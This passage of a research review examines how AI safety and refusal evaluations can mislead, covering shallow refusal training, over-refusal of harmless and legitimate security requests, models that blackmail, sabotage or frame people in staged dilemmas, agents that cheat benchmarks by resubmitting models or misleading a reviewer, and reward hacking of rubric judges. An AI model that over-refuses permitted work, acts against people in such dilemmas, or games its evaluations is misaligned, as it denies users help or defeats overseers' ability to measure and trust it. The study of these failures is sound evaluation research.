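With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore made a model without safety training look almost as safe as one with it, probably because people who begin by declining a request in ordinary text rarely go on to fulfil it.

GPT-4 judged whole answers instead of matching phrases, so these low rates show that the base models wrote harmless text after a refusal opening. But the experiment also shows that safety training could get a nearly perfect score by changing only how answers begin.

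To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the trained model with its base version at each position $k$. They measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were, given the prompt $x$ and the answer so far:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

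The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had mainly changed the opening.

They suggest two reasons why a model may not learn to refuse partway through a harmful answer. First, people who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model never sees an example of this. Second, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces anything else during reinforcement learning, so training has no chance to correct what it would write after a different opening. An ordinary safety test misses the same problem because it only scores the answers the model normally gives.

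*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training updates a model. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss for that token is $-\log p$, and the slope of this loss with respect to the token's raw score is $-(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.99, the slope's magnitude is only 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from that token. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict the rest fairly well, so most of the learning happens in the first few words.

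Their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1 later in the answer. When they measured $p$ in two Llama models, it rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the slope is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why later tokens contribute less to training, but not why they would contribute nothing.

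Other work tries to extend safety training to the whole answer. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to notice when its own answer has become harmful and to change course. The researchers considered phrase matching too brittle to use as a reward, so they used two models that judge the answer's content. This is a better training target, but an evaluator who later used the same two judges would again be measuring what training had optimised.

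### What refusal statements do to harmless prompts

A stock refusal also affects how a model treats harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and the reasons that follow it. They trained four base models on different combinations of these parts. The training data always contained the same 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful prompts, so only the form of the safety answers varied.

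A judge model decided whether the trained models complied with two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety answers in training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
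| One of 15 statements, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

Training without the refusal statement raised the share of harmless prompts answered on the first set from 39% to 71%. The five models differed little on the harmful prompts. Leaving out the statement may make models slightly less safe, because compliance on the second harmful set rose from 2% to 6%, and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. But on four harder sets of harmful prompts, the models trained only on reasons complied slightly less often on average than those trained on statements and reasons (20% against 21% for Llama, and 15% against 16% for Mistral).

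The friendly greeting did almost as much damage as the refusal statement. The greeting doesn't mention safety, so repetition seems to be part of the problem. A model can learn to associate a fixed opening with prompts that look a certain way, and then produce that opening for similar prompts. Varying the refusal statement helped, but less than removing it.

Kim and Kim tested this idea with five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each of five training sets, they added the refusal statement only to answers whose prompt contained one chosen word. They then tried 50 harmless prompts for each word. When the chosen word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the model trained on "drug" statements still answered 88% of them. The result for "money" prompts is less clear, because the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money"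 was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any of the other four was. The refusal statement therefore had some effect on prompts without the chosen word.

Answer length does not explain the main result. Kim and Kim cut each set of reasons to its first sentence, which made the training answers about as long as a bare refusal statement (98 characters versus 89). Models trained on these short reasons still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements alone.

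Counting refusals with a list of refusal phrases could easily rank these models in the wrong order. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons replied that this is "highly illegal and dangerous" and suggested professional help. Its answer contains no standard refusal phrase, so many lists would count it as compliance.

### Judging the whole answer

The obvious remedy is to have a person or a model read the whole answer. A careful reader would recognise the reply about the house as a refusal, though many phrase lists would miss it.

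The more dangerous error is counting an answer as a refusal when it sounds cautious but then complies. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3 gave safe answers to 85.5% of new harmful prompts, compared with 93.8% for the one-billion-parameter version. When they read answers from a separate set of tests, they found that the larger model often added an ethical disclaimer and then provided the harmful content in full. If the disclaimer contains a listed phrase, phrase matching counts the answer as a refusal.

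How badly a phrase list performs depends on the models and prompts. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) found that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless prompts and differed only slightly from human labels on harmful ones. On *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusal in 44 categories, phrase matching had only 37.4% agreement with people, compared with 83.8% for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on human judgments. The fine-tuned judge had an advantage because it had seen human judgments of other answers to each prompt. Two existing safety classifiers without this training did about as poorly as the phrase list, with 40.8% and 37.2% agreement.

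A judge's definition of refusal must also suit the prompt. Kim and Kim's judge for harmful prompts counted an answer as compliance even if it addressed the request only indirectly. This is sensible when the concern is harmful help, but on harmless prompts it counts evasive answers as compliance. This judge's agreement with people on harmless prompts was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A stricter judge, which assessed whether the answer actually met the request, reached 0.81.

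Judge models can also mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take spoken input, people checked 500 verdicts from a judge model. The judge missed three unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. A developer who trained a model to give such explanations could therefore see its safety score fall, even though its answers had become more useful and were still safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models can also rely on refusal wording when they decide that an answer is safe.

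Specialist content is even harder to judge. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxins and screened the results with biological software. The best language-model judge flagged only 17.5% of the outputs that the software flagged. The software only predicts whether an output would work, but the comparison suggests that reading the text is not enough to identify harmful outputs in this field.

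Their results also show that refusal and harm can be only loosely related. The rank correlation between a model's refusal rate and its rate of flagged outputs was −0.05. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their rates of flagged outputs were almost the same, at 24.1% and 24.4%. Among ten models that refused nothing, the rate of flagged outputs ranged from zero to 24.4%, because some could not produce a plausible design. A model can therefore have a low rate of harmful content because it is careful or because it is incapable.

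### Adding harmless prompts

Even a perfect judge of content would give full marks to a model that refuses everything, because none of its answers would be harmful. To detect such a model, evaluators need harmless prompts as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, combine the two refusal rates in what they call the harm gap:

$$\Delta=r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{harmless}}$$

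If both kinds of prompt count equally, the share of correct decisions is $(1+\Delta)/2$. This table compares a model that refuses everything with two others. The third row uses the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary prompts, and the last column assumes a test with 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | Correct, equal weight | Correct, 900 and 100 prompts |
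|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Refuses selectively | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 91% | 91.8% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on harmful prompts alone. It does no better than a model that refuses nothing when harmful and harmless prompts have equal weight. Adding a few harmless prompts to a large harmful set barely helps, because the model that refuses everything still scores within two points of the selective one (last column).

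The harm gap should not replace the two refusal rates used to calculate it. A model that refuses 60% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones has the same gap as a model that refuses 100% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones. Someone who worries mainly about serious misuse would prefer the second model, while someone running a homework helper might prefer the first.

Zhang and colleagues found a real model that behaved like the first row. They gave four open models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, first as ordinary text and then in an unusual format. The two sets covered matching topics, so a model could not separate them by subject alone. In the unusual format, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful prompts. It might have been responding to the harm, or it might have been refusing anything in that format. Either would produce the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, so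 testing more of them could not have shown which was right. The model also refused 99% of the harmless prompts, compared with 10% in ordinary text, which showed that it was refusing because of the format.

| Model | Harmful refused, unusual format | Harmless refused, unusual format | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
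| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

On harmful prompts, the four models' refusal rates differed by only 0.08. Four identical models typically differed by 0.04 in simulations, so the refusal rate on these prompts barely distinguished the models. On harmless prompts, the refusal rates differed by 0.69.

Testing harmless prompts also revealed progress that testing only harmful prompts would have missed. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published its checkpoints from three successive stages of training. Between the first and last stages, its refusal rate on harmful prompts in the unusual format fell from 0.99 to 0.94, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Its harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46 (95% interval for the increase: 0.14 to 0.38). Someone who looked only at harmful prompts might have concluded that training had done nothing or had made the model slightly less safe.

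These results depend on the format. In a second unusual format, Llama's harm gap was 0.18 instead of zero. Mistral refused every prompt in that format, but it couldn't read the format at all, so its refusals don't show whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse everything in such a format, since few legitimate users would write that way. They criticize the usual score because it cannot show which models refuse everything.

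### How often safe models refuse harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless prompts in ordinary formats. Deniz and colleagues tested 24 models on newly written prompts and found that models with higher safety scores on harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). Claude 3.5, for example, responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful prompts but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.3-70B responded safely to only 51.7% of the harmful prompts but answered 98.7% of the harmless ones.

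Deniz and colleagues interpret this correlation as a single scale from refusal to compliance. That is a fair description of many of the models, but some scored well on both measures. Claude 4.5 scored 93.2% on safety and answered 96.8% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-5 scored 96.9% on safety and answered 92.8%. High safety scores therefore don't require a model to refuse many harmless prompts, and the correlation is better explained by how developers have trained models to date than by a limit on what is possible.

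In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in 2,390 conversations from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused most often when asked to secure a system (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%).

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since students use such words more in some tasks than in others. A classifier given only whether a request contained these words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one given a numerical summary of the whole text predicted them well. The models were therefore probably responding to a general resemblance to harmful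 requests and not just to single words.

Models refused 21.8% of the requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the first group without that claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison that the claim itself increased refusals, because the tasks stayed the same.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% has limits. It comes from three 2024 models, whose rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Campbell and colleagues used text patterns to count refusals, including generic advice that avoided practical details. The figure is therefore open to the same errors as other phrase-based scores, although the researchers checked their patterns against human judgments.

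### Scoring safety and usefulness together

A separate set of harmless prompts shows whether a model refuses too much, but not whether a safe answer to a difficult prompt is useful. Researchers studying truthfulness encountered this problem early. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

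The choice still affects current rankings. Deniz and colleagues' test of factual questions gives credit for "I don't know" and penalises only wrong answers. GPT-5 came first with 92.9% and Gemini 3 second with 92.7%, but GPT-5 declined to answer 2.7% of the questions and Gemini 3 only 0.1%. If only correct answers counted, Gemini 3 would lead by 92.7% to 90.2%. Claude 4.5, which declined 6.3% of the questions, would fall from third place into the lower half of the 24 models. The credit would matter more for a model whose training rewarded it for saying "I don't know".

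OpenAI built a similar combination into safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a prompt was acceptable, then either answered in full or refused. The new method rewards the model for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. One reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

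$$r=h\cdot s$$

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. This table uses invented scores to compare the product with a simple average:

| Answer to a risky request | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
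| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

When the reward is an average, harmful instructions score almost as high as a bare refusal. With a product instead, harmful instructions score zero and a bare refusal scores very low, so a model that refuses everything would get a poor reward even on harmful prompts.

Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

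That last gain is close to a forced metric. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and a concrete alternative 3. Training rewarded the model for replacing bare refusals with the other two kinds of answer, so a higher score is mainly evidence that the training worked as intended, not that users benefited.

Human reviewers provide better evidence because they used their own judgment and didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. The new model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. Reviewers can still mistake a polite alternative for a useful one, but training did not directly optimise their verdicts.

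The reward also depends on how serious a failure is, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Yuan and colleagues graded the potential harm of unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

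Phrase matching is a poor test of a model trained this way. The model may open with "Sorry" and then offer useful general information, or it may give a safe partial answer with no refusal phrase. Phrase matching would count the first answer as a refusal and the second as compliance, although both may be what the developer wanted.

### Where refusal is the goal

Developers do want models to refuse some requests. Yuan and colleagues describe a policy under which a model should decline if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information requested would normally be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise keeps the boundary between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer, and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. When a model should refuse, the refusal rate directly measures the intended behaviour, so a more elaborate helpfulness score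 could hide a failure to refuse.

Refusal tests can also predict how models will do on new prompts. Deniz and colleagues compared nine established safety tests with new ones they wrote. The average of all nine had essentially no rank correlation with the new results (−0.016). Seven of the tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and their average had a correlation of 0.670. The other two measured whether a classifier flagged the models' output, and they shifted the combined ranking in the opposite direction. This is a good reason to report refusal separately, much as the audit of HELM Safety recommended for its mixed scores. The correlation doesn't show that the models recognised harm, because a model that refuses everything would do well on both the old and the new prompts.

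If refusals contain nothing harmful, a refusal rate of $r$ also limits the share of harmful answers to $1-r$. In Quan and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3% of the requests, so at most 1.7% of its answers could be harmful, and the software flagged 1.1%. This limit is especially useful for specialist topics where judges can't assess the content reliably. But it is of little use for a model like GPT-5.2, whose refusal rate of 42.3% means that up to 57.7% of its answers could be harmful. It also fails if evaluators identify refusals by matching phrases, because an answer can contain such a phrase and still be harmful.

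## Tests kept out of alignment training

A model can also get a good safety score because its training examples resemble the test. The clearest case is Anthropic's staged dilemmas, in which a model can reach its goal by misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in these dilemmas in several ways, then checked the resulting models with a broader audit.

### Training on close copies of the test

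The test measures the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The first attempt at training on similar dilemmas lowered this rate only from 22% to 15%, although all of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts showed the right behaviour. A judge model had removed every transcript in which the assistant gave in.

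Kutasov and colleagues then gave the assistant an extra instruction while generating responses, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training. The assistant still resisted temptation but more often explained its ethical reasons. Expanding the best of these datasets from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

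The problem looks nearly solved on this test, but Anthropic's automated audit, a held-out evaluation that covers a much wider range of behaviour, showed no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Developers could tell from the 22% rate before training that something was wrong, but training removed that warning while leaving most of the problem in place.

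Anthropic's released models fit this account. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

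Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Here the test covers nearly all the behaviour developers want to change, so training on similar prompts is sensible. The staged dilemmas, by contrast, were only a sample of a much broader failure.

### Training on advice instead

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

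This dataset of 3 million tokens reduced misconduct in the staged dilemmas as much as 85 million tokens of close copies had. The resulting model also did better on the audit than the models trained on either the small or the large set of copies. The reduction depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewriting of the responses, the misconduct rate was 19%, so prompts about ethical dilemmas did little by themselves.

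A low rate of misconduct is stronger evidence after training on advice than after training on close copies. Suppose training has either improved the model's conduct broadly or taught it only to handle cases like those in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a low rate multiplies the odds of a broad improvement by

$$\frac{P(\text{low rate}\mid\text{broad improvement})}{P(\text{low rate}\mid\text{narrow improvement})}$$

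This table uses invented probabilities and assumes that a broad improvement had a 25% chance before the test:

| | Close copies | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low rate if the improvement is broad | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a low rate if the improvement is narrow | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.06 | 8 |
| Chance of a broad improvement after the test | 26% | 73% |

If a model is trained on close copies of a test, even a narrow improvement would probably produce a low rate, so a low rate barely changes the odds that the improvement is broad. If training completely fixes the metric, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change. After training on giving advice, a test of how the model acts for itself is more informative, because a model that had only learned to give good advice would be less likely to behave well on it.

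The staged dilemmas were not fully held out from the advice data either. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on these dilemmas, so their choice of method depended partly on the test. Both kinds of training data were also about breaking rules to reach a goal. The better audit result is therefore important additional evidence, although the audit was an older version and covers a limited set of failures.

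Other training data were even less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which were not written to target blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Although 19% is still high, the fall may be better evidence of broad improvement than a rate of 1% after training on close copies of the test.

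### Separate tests for separate jobs

Researchers can plan for this problem by using different tests to develop, choose and evaluate a method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the research. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model, and trying again after seeing the scores.

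| Measure | What the agents received | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Names and scores, but no test questions | The agents tried to raise these scores |
| One hidden benchmark | No scores or questions | The researchers chose among the leading methods |
| Petri audit | No scores or questions | The researchers tested the chosen method |

The public benchmarks played the part of training measures, even though the agents could not train on their questions. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score $s_b^0$ and a perfect score the new method closed:

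$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on all the benchmarks for a given failure. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean made it harder to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

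The hidden benchmark was a validation set, because the researchers used it to decide which leading method to examine further, so the winner's score on it could include some luck. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model being tested. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Petri was a true test in the main experiments, because nobody used it there to choose a method.

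The chosen methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. The hidden benchmark also provided some held-out evidence. Before Chen and colleagues used it to choose anything, the top method on the public benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten failures.

They also audited methods from different parts of the rankings for two failures. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, compared with 8.1 for a method near the bottom of the ranking, 5.4 for one near the middle and 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, the untrained model scored 8.7, compared with 7.8 near the bottom, 2.5 near the middle and 2.1 for the winner. Lower scores are better, so methods near the middle of the public ranking did much better in the audits than those near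 the bottom, but the winners did about as well as those near the middle.

The public benchmarks may have stopped measuring real progress at high scores, or these small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they could not distinguish between these explanations or rule out a slow, steady improvement.

### What happens with only one benchmark

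When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single benchmark to optimise, the gains did not generalise. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had optimised. On two other benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on the first and closed 2.0% of it on the second.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

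Some methods scored well by refusing more requests. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. A separate test of harmless requests therefore strongly affected which methods could win.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Agents also built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Only one cheating run reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

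Luck can also inflate the winning score in an honest search. Chen and colleagues note that each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, which biases its score upwards. Suppose 150 methods, each with a true score of 50%, are evaluated on a 200-question test. If their errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about nine points too high. The winner's score on a test that wasn't used to pick it would not have this bias.

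### When the audit becomes the target

In further experiments, the agents optimised Petri itself. The audit was then no longer held out, even though it still invented new conversations.

In one of these experiments, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents had been searching for solutions that did well on this audit, so the small gap does not show that the two models were almost equally safe. Chen and colleagues say the result covers only the ten failures they measured, not alignment overall.

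They ran similar searches on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. To stop the agents from winning through refusals, they rejected any model that refused significantly more harmless requests than the untrained one. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but failed this check, while the best accepted submission reached 21.61. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

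Both winners barely passed the over-refusal check, which rejected a model if the entire 95% interval for its score was above a limit. For the smaller model, the limit was 1.024 and the winner's interval began at 1.024. For the larger model, the limit was 1.005 and the interval began at 1.004. A search that maximises one score while limiting another often pushes the second to its limit. Any winner was therefore nearly certain to pass the refusal check, and both winners may have refused slightly more than the untrained models.

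The public safety benchmarks from the main experiments could serve as held-out tests for these models, because the new searches did not optimise them.

### Judges shared by training and evaluation

A test can also be connected to training through its judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that writes the training answers is related to the model that later judges the results. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged comparisons between the fine-tuned copies.

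Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of teacher $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge. For two teachers, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

where $\bar W_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, and $\bar W_j$ is the average of $W_{jj}$ and $W_{ji}$. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

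The students of GPT-4o and Gemini had an average score of 23.6% over two benchmarks. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

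Choosing a judge from a more distant series removed most of the measured bias. But the score detects only differences between two judges. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%, which could mean that neither favoured its own student or that both had similar preferences.

The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, which suggests that the students had picked up recognisable habits from their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

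Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their main experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the Petri conversations, but the rules barred agents from copying training answers from Claude or any other frontier model.

A judge can have a more direct effect when it supplies the reward during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, or lists of criteria a good answer should meet. During training, a single judge decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies later checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

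At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own scores did not indicate that training should stop.

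The panel replaced the training judge but used the training rubrics, so the evaluation was not fully independent of training. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model even to one trained with the strong judge. They did so on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. Training had made answers more complete, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A more independent evaluation would therefore need a different rubric, or none, as well as a different judge.

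Such a check can also provide evidence that a training method works. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a model trained with an expert-designed rubric still showed improvements when two judges from other model families scored its answers without the rubric.

Using a larger judge for the final evaluation may not show whether a model's answers have improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one. They found that models trained with the small judges could score highly with the larger judge and on the Arena-Hard benchmark without giving better answers.

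### How repeated selection wears out a test

Even if a test's questions stay secret, a developer can learn something about them from the scores. A developer who keeps the changes that raise the score will gradually choose some that happen to suit those questions.

The problem is small if the developer chooses all $k$ models before seeing any results. With $n$ independent questions, each scored between 0 and 1, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every measured average is within

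$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the model's true average on questions of that kind. With 5,000 questions and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 1.9 points for one model and only 3.3 points for 1,000 models. The number of questions needed for a given margin grows roughly with the logarithm of $k$.

If the developer designs each model after seeing earlier scores, this calculation no longer applies. In the worst case, the number of questions needed to score every model accurately grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

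A leaderboard can reduce the damage by updating its score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that this works less well when a benchmark has several criteria. A model that isn't best overall may still be best for someone who cares more about one criterion, so more submissions count as improvements and reveal information. The worst case returns to $\sqrt{k}$ even if the number of criteria grows only with the logarithm of $k$.

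They demonstrated the problem by attacking four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent each prompt at random to one of two existing models, and the attacker used the leaderboard's responses to build a final combination of the two. One version of the leaderboard revealed a submission's task scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. With this version, the attacker's combination came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. The figure was 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score.

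These attacks used thousands of submissions, up to 32,768 on three of the benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes similar damage. Earlier studies that collected new test questions found that progress on old benchmarks mostly carried over to them.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) also found little overfitting from ordinary use. Their AI research agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks, including training a reward model. Some agents saw full validation scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. The agents with less feedback did as well or better.

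Restricting feedback also makes it possible to calculate a guarantee. Suppose an agent submits at most 50 models and stops after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. By the last improvement, there are at most $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible histories of yes-or-no answers. The first formula still applies if we replace $k$ with the number of histories and divide $\delta$ equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 questions, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the last.

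Safety benchmarks are usually much smaller. Those in Chen and colleagues' study averaged about 200 examples, and the same calculation gives margins of 12 and 23 points for a benchmark of that size. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors would probably be smaller, but limits this wide are not enough to confirm a modest improvement in safety.

Overfitting became common when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The researchers then gave a short description of each method to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The false gains disappeared, while methods that had not overfitted usually still worked. Developers could use the same check when they suspect that a method's score depends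 on particular test questions.

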